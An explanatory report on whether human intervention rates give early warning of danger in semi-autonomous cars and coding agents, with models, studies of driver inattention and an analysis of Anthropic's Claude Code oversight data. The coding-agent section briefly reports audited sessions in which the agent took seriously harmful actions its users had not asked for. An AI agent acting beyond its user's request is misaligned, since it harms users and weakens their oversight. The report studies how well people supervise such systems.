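# Human operator intervention rates as an early warning of rising risk in semi-autonomous systems

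## What an operator intervention is and why its frequency might warn of danger

A semi-autonomous system does most of a task by itself while a person supervises it and can take over, override it or answer its request for help. Examples include a car that steers and brakes for itself on a motorway, an aircraft on autopilot, hospital software that proposes a drug dose for a doctor to accept or reject, and a driverless taxi with staff on call in a distant office. An intervention is any act by which a human operator changes, stops or guides what the automated system is doing. Companies often log these acts, and some regulators collect the logs. The intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by exposure, which is the amount of operation measured in miles, hours or encounters of one kind. If the rate is higher this month than last, something has probably changed, such as the weather,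 the roads, the patients, the software or the operators themselves. A rising rate might therefore reveal a new danger before anyone gets hurt.

### How people step in

In a takeover, the human takes direct control, as when a supervising driver sees the car drifting towards a parked lorry and grabs the wheel. Fortune (2016) reported that human drivers had by then prevented Google's self-driving test cars from causing an accident 13 times.

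An override is a narrower intervention, in which the human rejects or replaces one output and leaves the rest of the system running. For example, a doctor might read the dose proposed by the software, remember that the patient has weak kidneys and enter a lower one. The software still proposes a dose for the next patient.

The other two kinds usually begin with the machine, and on the road they depend on how much of the driving the machine does. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, of which Levels 2 to 4 matter here. At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver is still driving and must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate as needed, according to a chart in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021). At Level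 3 (conditional automation), the system does all of the driving while it is switched on, but the person in the seat must be ready to take over. At Level 4 (high automation), the system must manage without a driver's help within the conditions its maker designed it for. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) identifies the main difference between Levels 3 and 4 as what happens when the car cannot continue. A Level 3 car hands control to a driver after some warning, while a Level 4 car never relies on one. Developers who test cars meant for Level 4 still put trained safety drivers behind the wheel, so takeovers happen in those cars too.

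At Level 3, the system requests the handover. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2025) simulated such handovers for cars approaching motorway road works. The car issues a take-over request, and the driver has a fixed time to respond, for example ten seconds. Drivers who respond in time regain control but may drive worse than usual for a short while, until they have taken in the surrounding traffic. If the driver does not respond, the car brakes at a steady rate, for example 3 metres per second squared, until it stops. From 108 kilometres an hour, that takes another ten seconds and 150 metres. In earlier modelling that the paper cites, the probability of such an automatic stop ranged from 7.7 to 16.2 per cent.

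A Level 4 car has no driver to fall back on, but a person outside the vehicle can provide remote assistance, usually at the vehicle's request. This person gives guidance without directly steering or braking. For instance, when a driverless taxi stops at a row of cones, a staff member looks at its camera pictures and confirms that it may pass through the opposite lane. The car then does the driving. The 2021 revision of the SAE standard separated remote assistance from remote driving, as Assembly noted. A remote driver operates the vehicle, so remote driving is a takeover from a distance. Fleets at this level need operations centres, and MITRE's *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (2025) gives advice on building and enlarging them, drawing on visits to several.

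Much of the public data counts disengagements, which are slightly different from all of these. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual mode, started by either the human or the system (California's reporting rules have their own legal wording). Most takeovers involve a disengagement, but a remote assistant's advice about the cones does not, because the car stays in automated mode. The doctor's lower dose does not involve one either. A company could therefore report very few disengagements while its staff guided its cars many times a day.

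An intervention is necessary if the system would otherwise have caused harm or failed to avoid it, and precautionary if the system would have coped without it. The driver often cannot tell which it was, and engineers sometimes try to find out by counterfactual replay, which means simulating what would have happened had the operator done nothing. A missed intervention is one the operator should have made but did not, or made too late. Missed interventions are not included in the intervention count, although these are the cases that end in crashes.

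### Why accident counts warn too late

Safety researchers distinguish lagging indicators, which count harm such as crashes or injuries, from leading indicators, which change before harm occurs. RAND's *The New AV Challenge* (2018) lists disengagements among the possible gauges of a self-driving car's progress, along with traffic violations and a measure of how safely the car moves among other road users. Researchers want such gauges because serious accidents are rare, even when a system is no safer than a human driver.

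Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, worked out how rare. Their benchmark was the American death rate on the roads in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Let F be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, here 0.0000000109, and let R = 1 − F be the chance of completing the mile without one. The chance of completing n miles in a row without a fatal failure is then R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. A fleet that is only as safe as human drivers could complete those miles by luck, so a tester who wants confidence C that the fleet is at least that safe must drive until the chance of such luck has shrunk to 1 − C:

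C = 1 − Rⁿ, and therefore n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 95 per cent confidence, dividing ln(0.05), about −2.996, by ln(R), about −0.0000000109, gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour cover 60,000 miles a day, so they would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the lower bound, since it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to estimate its actual death rate to within 20 per cent. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of deaths recorded, and reaching 20 per cent takes (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take 400 years. Less serious events accumulate faster. The table also applies the two formulas to Kalra and Paddock's benchmarks for reported injuries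 and crashes, with the time the hundred cars would need in brackets.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed to show a rate no higher | Miles needed to estimate that rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion (400 years) |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million (65 days) | 125 million (5.7 years) |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million (26 days) | 51 million (2.3 years) |

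The result does not depend on the year or the country. In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, her testimony to a committee of the US Congress, Kalra (2017) used the 2015 rate of 1.12 deaths and reached the same conclusion. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a study for the UK transport department, Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022) calculated a figure of a little over 600 million miles for British urban roads, which have fewer deaths per mile. A hundred slow shuttles would take almost 35 years to drive that far.

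A thousand cars would cover the 275 million miles in about fifteen months, so the distance is easier to reach for a large commercial operator than it was for Google's 55 test cars in 2016. But that distance is what it takes to prove that a fixed system is safe, while a warning has to detect a change. An average over fifteen months mixes the weeks before a change with the weeks after it. Perren and colleagues add that software updates, which may alter a vehicle's behaviour drastically, will probably come too often for enough collisions to accumulate between updates.

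Accident counts would reveal fairly quickly that a fleet was much more dangerous than human drivers. If its death rate were ten times the human one, it would cause a death about every 9 million miles on average, which a hundred cars cover in five months. That is quick compared with the other times in the table, but the counts would reveal the danger only after people had died.

Interventions are far more common than crashes. Xu and colleagues cite research that found an average of one crash for every 178 disengagements. If drivers intervene once every 1,000 miles, for example, a hundred cars will produce 96 interventions in less than two days, enough to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent. According to RAND's full report on measuring the safety of automated vehicles, the main advantage of leading measures in general is that testers can reach statistical confidence at much lower mileage.

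Interventions are quick to count, but that does not make them an early sign of harm. Perren and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet established how leading indicators correlate with risk for automated vehicles, and that nobody could until the vehicles were in use. Traffic Technology Today described disengagements as the most widely used leading metric and also found too little data to link such metrics to harm.

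### From changed conditions to harm

Interventions might become more frequent before accidents do because both can result from the same change in operating conditions. A change in the roads, weather, traffic, patients, equipment or other surroundings can expose the system to more situations that it handles badly. The people supervising it notice and step in more often, but they do not catch every failure, and eventually some of those they miss do harm.

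For example, a contractor might close a lane for road works on a stretch of motorway that automated cars have used for months without trouble. The cars could no longer follow the lane they expect, so take-over requests and unprompted takeovers would both become more common there. Most drivers would respond well, but a few would respond late. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, late or inadequate takeovers at road works readily led to new traffic conflicts, meaning encounters in which somebody has to brake or swerve to avoid a collision. Because the study modelled drivers with equations, it shows that this last step is plausible but provides little evidence of how often it happens.

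The chain depends on the assumption that people keep catching roughly the same share of the failures. Suppose a fleet meets 100 dangerous situations a month and its drivers catch 99. If road works double the number of situations and the drivers stay as alert as before, interventions rise from 99 to 198 and uncaught failures from one to two, so the increased danger is visible in the intervention count. If instead the roads stay the same but the drivers grow less attentive and catch only 95, interventions fall from 99 to 95, which looks like a slight improvement, while uncaught failures rise from one to five.

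RAND warned that as a system improves, safety drivers need to act less often, and so may lose skill and become easier to distract. A low intervention rate can therefore mean that the system seldom needs help or that the driver has stopped watching, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

### Four tests for the evidence

To work as an early warning, the intervention rate must change before harm occurs, track the underlying danger, change less for harmless reasons, and leave time to act. A record can meet only some of these conditions.

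To show that the intervention rate rises before harm does, we would need a series of dated events in which interventions climb while harm is still at its usual level. Yearly totals could show that companies with many disengagements also have many crashes, but the crashes might have come first, or a crash might have made drivers nervous and more likely to intervene.

An intervention rate moves with the underlying danger if it rises when the system becomes more dangerous and falls only when it becomes safer. Starsky Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks, described on HackerNoon how its own measure failed to do this. The company displayed miles per disengagement prominently on a status board, and management made it clear that investors cared about the number. It improved for several weeks. Then the chief technology officer rode along in the truck and found that it still had its faults.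 The safety driver had not been intervening when those faults posed no threat to other traffic, believing that this helped the company. RAND added that the link between any stand-in measure and crashes should not depend on circumstances, for instance by being strong at high speed and weak at low speed.

The intervention rate can rise for many harmless reasons. RAND called disengagements an imperfect measure because drivers differ in their aversion to risk and receive different instructions from their companies, so a new group of cautious drivers could raise the rate without any change in the cars. Starsky also provoked some disengagements on purpose, to check that the truck would not operate in situations outside its design limits. The record can include such interventions, but if they move the rate as much as a real hazard does, an operator learns very little from a jump.

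The last condition is enough lead time between an indicator's alarm and the harm. The time needed depends on the remedy. A fleet manager can close a route to automated cars within minutes of deciding to, while correcting the software and testing the correction may take weeks. Lead time is also shortened because the alarm can't sound until enough interventions have accumulated to distinguish a rise from ordinary variation.

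## How hazards, machine faults and operator behaviour change the rate

When a fleet of supervised cars logs more interventions, the cause may be the roads, the software or the drivers. A small model with four quantities helps separate these causes.

### A model with four quantities

For every 1,000 miles that the fleet drives:

- *n* is the number of demanding situations the cars meet, such as road works or a cyclist swerving round a parked van.
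- *p* is the chance that the machine mishandles one of them.
- *q* is the chance that the driver catches the failure in time.
- *u* is the number of precautionary interventions.

The machine mishandles np situations. Drivers catch npq of these failures and miss the remaining np(1 − q). The log contains the failures they caught plus the precautionary interventions, so:

intervention rate = npq + u

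uncaught failures = np(1 − q)

If n = 100, p = 0.02, q = 0.95 and u = 3, the machine fails an average of twice every 1,000 miles and drivers catch 1.9 of those failures. Adding the three precautionary interventions gives a rate of 4.9 interventions per 1,000 miles. Drivers miss the other 0.10 failures per 1,000 miles, or one every 10,000 miles. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same for rates per patient or per flight. The table changes one quantity at a time.

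| Case | Interventions per 1,000 miles | Uncaught failures per 1,000 miles | Share of interventions that were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.9 | 0.10 | 39% |
| Twice as many demanding situations (n = 200) | 6.8 | 0.20 | 56% |
| Machine twice as likely to fail (p = 0.04) | 6.8 | 0.20 | 56% |
| More nervous drivers (u = 4.9) | 6.8 | 0.10 | 28% |
| Less attentive drivers (q = 0.80) | 4.6 | 0.40 | 35% |

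A harder road, a worse machine and nervous drivers all produce the same intervention rate of 6.8. The first two double the danger, but nervous drivers do not change it. A manager who has only the total rate therefore cannot tell whether to close a route, withdraw a software release or do nothing.

When drivers become less attentive, as in the earlier example, the intervention rate falls slightly while uncaught failures quadruple. Drivers initially catch 1.9 of every 2 failures. If they miss another 0.3, total interventions fall by only 6 per cent, but uncaught failures rise from 0.1 to 0.4. The better the drivers are to begin with, the more a lapse of a given size multiplies the number of uncaught failures.

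Changes can also cancel out. Suppose demanding situations double while drivers' growing trust in the car lowers q to 0.80 and u to 1.7. The rate stays at 4.9, but uncaught failures rise to 0.80, eight times the original number.

A company can distinguish a harder road from a worse machine by counting demanding situations, such as road works, and dividing interventions by that count instead of by miles. If the cars pass twice as many road works but drivers intervene as often as before at each one, harder roads explain the rise in interventions. If drivers intervene more often at each one, the machine is the more likely cause, especially if the rise appears only in cars with the newest software.

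Judging whether each intervention was necessary, for instance by counterfactual replay, helps to identify nervous drivers. The share of interventions that are necessary rises from 39 to 56 per cent when hazards double, and falls from 39 to 28 per cent when drivers become nervous. This method is much less useful for detecting inattention, which lowers the share only to 35 per cent. To detect a fall in q, a company needs evidence other than the interventions themselves. It can monitor attention, search recordings for failures that drivers missed, or plant test events and count how many the drivers catch.

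The model treats q and u as separate, but in practice both depend on how readily a person steps in. Someone who acts at the first doubt will catch more failures but also interrupt the machine unnecessarily more often. A fall in precautionary interventions can therefore look like greater efficiency when operators are also catching fewer failures. The value of n depends on where drivers choose to switch the system on, as well as on the roads themselves.

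### Why drivers step in when the car would have coped

People take over for many reasons besides danger. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. They excluded planned turns, lane changes and stops, along with cases too unclear to judge, which left 6,206. About 62 per cent of the raw count was therefore either useless or doubtful as evidence of a problem. The remaining takeovers did reflect danger, as they were more likely when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead more urgently than a model of human braking predicted.

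*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) gives the most detailed account of drivers' reasons for disengaging automation. It draws on interviews with 103 users of two Level 2 systems, Tesla's Autopilot and FSD Beta, a test version of a system that also steered through towns.

Many drivers expected the car to fail and took over without waiting to see if it would. When turning left through a gap in oncoming traffic, one driver was sometimes "just not willing to find out" whether the car would accelerate in time. Another braked before the car did about 80 per cent of the time when traffic ahead slowed quickly, despite being "pretty sure" the car would have stopped. If that driver was right, nearly all of those interventions belong in u. Nordhoff and De Winter point out that some of the reported takeovers may have been unnecessary, since nobody knows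 what the car would have done.

Other reasons had little to do with safety. One driver switched the system off near a woman walking her dog, mainly because he or she was embarrassed by the clumsy turn the car might make in front of her. Some drivers took over because they were late and the car drove too cautiously, or because they enjoyed driving. Several did so because their spouses would not tolerate the system. Others switched it off by accident when they turned the wheel slightly too hard in response to a prompt to show they were holding it. The number of interventions could therefore change with the passengers or the time of day even if the software and the roads stayed the same.

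In the interviews, drivers also reported driving manually in heavy traffic, in unfamiliar cities and when they were tired. Those miles do not count as automated driving, so the intervention rate describes the roads where people already trust the car. The four quantities can hide this effect. If a company persuades its customers to use the system in more places, n will rise and the rate will probably rise too, even if each road is as safe as before.

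One driver knew a motorway bend where the map data was wrong, and always switched Autopilot off before it and on again afterwards. That fault could add an intervention to every trip, even though the risk to this driver was small because they never used Autopilot on the bend. A visitor who did not know about the fault would be in more danger, but the log might show no intervention.

Software updates can also change how much drivers use the system. One interviewee tried each update on the same stretches of road and, if it did something really bad on one of them a few times, stopped using it there until the next update. Drivers like this one would push the intervention rate up in the days after a bad release, while they tested it. The rate would then fall back as they gave up, even though the software had not improved. To detect this, a company has to track how much people use the system as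 well as how often they intervene.

These interviews do not show how common each reason is. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited through online forums and social media, and 91 per cent of the participants were men and 30 per cent were engineers. Paid safety drivers also work under instructions that private owners do not have. But the reasons are ordinary, so any count of takeovers by private owners probably includes many made for these reasons. Asking drivers to record a reason for each takeover, and comparing the same drivers on the same roads, would remove some of this noise.

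### How attention changes with use

Nervous drivers cause false alarms by intervening unnecessarily, and inattentive drivers can keep the intervention rate low even when risk is rising. Drivers may pay less attention as they come to trust a system that seldom needs them. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an interview study of people who use Tesla's FSD, many participants said their confidence grew gradually with repeated use. One recalled that the car "drove perfectly" in a storm when they could barely see through the windscreen. That driver's trust grew even though they could hardly have noticed a mistake in those conditions. Some participants also noticed changes in their attention and in their confidence when driving manually.

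Trust in automation affects where drivers look. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, cites earlier research in which drivers who trusted automation more watched the road less. Researchers have lent people cars and filmed them to see whether this pattern develops on real roads.

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) studied 29 Boston-area drivers who each used a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system kept it in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Analysts watched video of the drivers on motorways and similar roads and recorded when their hands and eyes were occupied with something else, such as a phone, the car's screen or food. Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups by software version.

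| Group | Time distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Time distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Time distracted in manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Time distracted in manual driving, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Drivers in groups A and B were at first more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the end they were less careful. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. The researchers had put more emphasis on the system's benefits when training that group, and its members also drove far more.

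The figures for the last fortnight come from very little driving with Pilot Assist, about one hour in group A and 36 minutes in group B. Only group B's rise was statistically significant. An earlier analysis of group A found that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention after a month, according to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body financed by insurers. That result and the later one for group A come largely from the same ten people, so they should not count as separate findings. Still, by the end, all three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it.

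In a second study, *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) gave a Tesla Model 3 for a month to each of 14 people who had never used partial automation. They recorded 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. When the car detects no movement of the steering wheel for a while, it flashes a silent reminder. If the driver ignores this, it beeps. If the driver still doesn't respond, it sounds a continuous tone, slows down and locks Autopilot off for the rest of the trip.

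Between the first week and the fourth, reminders that went no further than the silent flash rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while those that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Over the same period, drivers spent more time on other activities and looked away from the road more often. They had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80 per cent of reminders in the first week and 43 per cent in the fourth. They had learned how long they could ignore a reminder before it escalated, and they responded just in time to prevent that. Tracking only the escalated reminders would therefore have given the false impression that drivers were becoming more attentive.

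Drivers' visible behaviour improved on the measure that had consequences for them, while the thing it was supposed to measure got worse. Reminders are not interventions, but something similar might happen to an intervention count. The sample was small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car locked somebody out, so the exact rates may not hold for other drivers.

A company can compare the intervention rate with a measure of drivers' attention, provided that measure is reasonably good. If drivers spend more time looking away while interventions fall, the fall is poor evidence that the car has improved. Autopilot's monitoring in this study relied on a sensor that detected force on the wheel. In 52 per cent of the silent reminders that analysts could judge, the driver already had a hand on the wheel. On 126 occasions, drivers satisfied the sensor with a knee or another part of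 the body. Drivers would find it harder to fool a camera aimed at their eyes, but a camera cannot show whether someone looking at the road is thinking about it.

Both studies measured attention, and estimating q, the share of failures that drivers catch, from attention takes a further step. Hazards also affect q. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) tested drivers in a simulator as they took over for either a pedestrian or a crash ahead, with no other task, during a conversation, or while holding information in memory. The type of hazard affected their driving more than the extra task did, and pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres.

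This is some evidence against blaming everything on distraction, although a conversation, unlike a phone, leaves the eyes free. It also means that q might fall when a fleet moves from motorways to streets full of pedestrians, even if the drivers are just as attentive as before. A company that wants to know whether its drivers have become less reliable should therefore compare their responses to the same kind of hazard.

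### What happens when developers supervise coding agents

Software development provides much more data on how people change their supervision with experience. A coding agent is a program that writes software, edits files and runs commands for a developer. The developer can approve each action beforehand, or let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, examines how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code.

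Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. One might expect these more trusting users to interrupt less, but they interrupted more. New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted in 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users in around 9 per cent. (A turn is a stretch of work that lasts until the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

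Anthropic attributes this to a change in how users supervise the agent. A beginner who checks every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, and so rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and interrupts when something goes wrong. Refusals and interruptions are both interventions, so the user is replacing one kind with another. A company that counted only interruptions would see the rate nearly double even if the agent made the same number of mistakes.

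Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which would raise n, as Anthropic acknowledges. The software also asks for approval by default, which pushes beginners towards checking every action whatever their preference. Experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The data on experience covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

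Many interruptions also had nothing to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The percentages are approximate because Claude, the AI model behind the agent, sorted the interruptions into these categories.

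By a different count in the same study, interventions fell. Anthropic's own staff went from 5.4 interventions per session in August to 3.3 in December, which is encouraging because the agent's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled over the same period. Readers can disagree even about the study's basic result. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded that experienced users do not intervene much more often, although the rate nearly doubles with experience, from 5 to 9 per cent.

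Interruptions are also only part of supervision. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers begin overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan the work, and continue when they verify the results. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who delegate much of the reviewing to other agents and do the less routine checks themselves. If a reviewing agent catches half of the failures first, the human will intervene less often, and the work may really be safer. If the reviewing agent later gets worse, human interventions may rise even though the agent doing the work has not changed.

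Interruptions still have some use as a signal because they respond to the agent's mistakes. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57 per cent of developers reported watching the agent's output and intervening when needed, most often because it had departed from what they intended or from the scope of the task. Anthropic reads the higher interruption rate among experienced users as a sign of active monitoring. That may well be right, but the rate cannot show what share of the agent's mistakes these users catch.

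Planted test events measure this share much more directly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of this kind, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's commands one by one. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when it appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

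The model behaves differently at such low values of q. A drop from 0.17 to 0.05 cuts the number of failures that people catch by about 70 per cent, which would be visible in a count of justified refusals. Uncaught failures rise by only about 14 per cent, because people were already missing most of them. The intervention count is therefore least sensitive to inattention in systems with very good operators, where inattention also multiplies the danger most.

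Anthropic published the result in support of its decision to replace manual approval with an automated check, which is one reason to be careful with it. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this might have made them more careful. Real users approve 97 per cent of such requests but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so they evidently do examine some of what it shows them. A company's override rate would therefore be very different depending on whether it counted requests or plans.

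Planted tests would let a car fleet gather evidence quickly. With the invented numbers above, the machine fails twice every 1,000 miles, so it would take 50,000 miles to observe how drivers respond to 100 failures. A hundred planted tests would give the same amount of information at once. Attentive drivers would miss about 5 and inattentive ones about 20. Nobody should plant a real steering failure in traffic, so the tests would have to be run in a simulator, on a closed track or with a harmless signal on the road. Drivers may behave differently under those conditions. The company should keep the tests out of its ordinary intervention count.

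### How targets and blame suppress the count

Operators have changed their behaviour without anyone asking them to, but employers can also cause the same changes by rewarding a low number of interventions, as Starsky Robotics did with its display of miles per disengagement.

Drivers given such a target cannot cut out only the unnecessary interventions, because they have to decide before they know what the car will do. Suppose a manager asks drivers to intervene only when they are sure they need to, and u falls from 3 to 1 as a result. Drivers who wait to be sure will sometimes wait too long, so suppose q also falls, from 0.95 to 0.85. The intervention rate drops from 4.9 to 2.7, which the manager would count as a success, but uncaught failures triple from 0.10 to 0.30.

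Blame discourages intervention in much the same way. If a supervisor reviews each intervention and criticises the unnecessary ones, the driver learns that stepping in can bring criticism, while waiting usually has no consequences because the car copes and nobody asks questions. A reactor operator deciding whether to shut down a plant by hand faces a similar choice, since an unnecessary shutdown is expensive. Waiting too long can have severe consequences for the driver, but these are rare, and the person who set the target may not connect them to it.

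Starsky is one company's account of its own mistake, and it does not show how large such effects usually are. The better-documented cases involve penalties that cars impose on private drivers. Some Teslas shut drivers out of Autopilot for the rest of a trip if they exceed a certain speed. Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed a driver who avoided this by switching the system off, speeding past other cars and switching it on again. The penalty therefore caused interventions unrelated to any hazard. In the month-long Tesla study, drivers learned to respond to reminders faster because of the threat of a lockout, and did other things in between. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, commented in its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel will do exactly that.

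The simplest remedy is to stop using the count to judge drivers. A company can promise not to penalise drivers for unnecessary interventions and tolerate the extra false alarms. In the model, raising u from 3 to 4.9 makes the record noisier but does not increase the danger. Managers may find this hard to accept if investors or regulators compare their totals with a competitor's.

A company can also audit its recordings for missed interventions. Reviewers watch stretches of driving in which nobody intervened and work out how often somebody should have. Choosing the stretches at random would be slow. At 0.10 uncaught failures per 1,000 miles, reviewers would have to watch about 10,000 miles to find one, which at 30 miles an hour is more than 300 hours of video. It makes more sense to start with moments when the car braked hard, came very close to something or passed through a place where other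 drivers had intervened. Reviewers should still check some random stretches, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may not brake at all. The failure to intervene was obvious after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, but an audit is useful only if it finds such failures when nobody has been hurt.

Such audits are already possible for coding agents. Anthropic had a model re-examine sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those in which users had approved actions manually, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. This rate applies only to flagged sessions, not ordinary ones, and depends on a model's grading. But it measures failures that users did not stop, which a log of interruptions or refusals cannot show.

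The audit helps to interpret the intervention rate. If interventions fall by half over a few months and reviewers find fewer missed interventions in comparable driving, the system has probably improved. If reviewers find more, the drivers have probably become less attentive or more reluctant to step in, and the company should act on that even though the intervention rate has fallen.

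## How one intervention is detected, timed and judged necessary

A takeover that lasts a few seconds leaves several traces in a car's log. The driver's foot touches the brake, the system switches to manual, the car slows down, and someone later watches the video and classifies the event. Engineers who rely on different traces can count different numbers of interventions in the same drive or attribute them to different causes.

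### One takeover in the logs

In a hypothetical case, a Level 2 car is travelling at 25 metres a second on a motorway, 40 metres behind a van doing 20. The car isn't slowing down, so the driver brakes. The log might then contain the following events, with times measured from the switch to manual mode.

| Time | What happens | What the engineer has to work with |
|---|---|---|
| −0.08 s | The driver presses the brake | A brake signal, with the system still on |
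| 0 s | The system switches to manual | The system's own status signal |
| 0 to 1.2 s | Braking builds up while the gap still shrinks | Speed and distance to the van |
| About 2 s | The safety margin is back to what it was at the switch | Speed and distance to the van |
| Later | A reviewer watches the video | A label, such as "reaction to a slow vehicle" |

The van is invented, but the timings are typical of ADAS-TO, the collection of 20-second recordings that Wang and Zhou analysed. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers acted before the logged switch. The median interval between the action and the switch was 0.08 seconds. This makes little difference to the driving, but the order of the two events is one of the few clues to whether the driver or the system ended the automated driving.

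That clue is often unreliable. *ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier, slightly smaller version of the collection, in which 61.7 per cent of recordings sampled the signals only ten times a second. Samples a tenth of a second apart cannot reliably show which of two events came first if they were 0.08 seconds apart.

The earlier paper also used a simple rule to decide who started each takeover. It credited whichever control the driver used first between 0.2 seconds before the switch and 0.5 seconds after it. Takeovers in which the driver used none were labelled "system", and these made up 13.7 per cent of the total. But a driver can also cancel the system with a button or stalk, without touching the wheel or pedals, and an engineer without the button signal would record that choice as the system disengaging on its own.

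In some cars, pressing the accelerator overrides the system without switching it off, while in others it ends automated mode. An engineer who counts every driver input would record an intervention in both kinds of car, but one who counts only disengagements would record one just in the second kind. Wang and Zhou left the accelerator out of their timing measure for this reason. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022), which covers about 97 hours of driving by two Tesla drivers, found that even small steering movements and speed changes led Autopilot to disengage.

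Reaction times are even harder to measure. At Level 3, timing starts with the car's take-over request. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that when the driver acts unprompted, the hazard often has no clear starting point. One engineer might start timing when a van comes into view and another when the gap to it begins to shrink, so their figures for the same driver could differ by several seconds.

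Someone then has to decide why the operator took over. Of the 16,446 ADAS-TO clips, reviewers classed 4,192 as turns, 3,090 as stops at lights or signs, 2,581 as lane changes and 254 as unusual or unclear. Wang and Zhou kept nearly all the remaining clips.

These labels are only moderately reliable. When members of the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, their labels matched the originals 79.4 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and where 1 is perfect, was 0.53. These two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 56 per cent agreement. A company's count of relevant takeovers could therefore change when it changes its reviewers, even if nothing has changed on the road.

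Takeovers are hardest to classify when a planned manoeuvre coincides with a risk. For the earlier paper, four experts reviewed 500 clips that automatic rules had already sorted into planned and reactive takeovers. The rules matched the experts' verdict in 84 per cent of cases. Most of the disagreements were borderline, such as a lane change that might have been a reaction to traffic. Yang, McKerral and colleagues found that when drivers braked to take over at normal motorway speed, they were often approaching an exit or slow traffic that they could see coming. An engineer who had only the brake signal could easily mistake this for a response to a sudden hazard.

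### Time-to-collision before and after the switch

To measure how urgent a takeover was, engineers often use time-to-collision, which is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speeds. If s is the gap between them and c is the speed at which it is closing, then:

time-to-collision = s / c

For the van, this is 40 / 5, or 8 seconds. The measure is defined only while the gap is closing. It isn't a forecast, since drivers usually brake.

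Time-to-collision can keep falling after the driver has started to brake. Let b be how much faster the car is losing speed than the vehicle ahead. Wang and Zhou show that time-to-collision changes at a rate of −1 + sb/c², so it starts to rise only when b exceeds c²/s. For the van, this threshold is 25 / 40, or about 0.6 metres per second squared. If the brakes took 1.2 seconds to take effect, the gap would shrink to 34 metres and the time-to-collision would fall to 6.8 seconds in that time.

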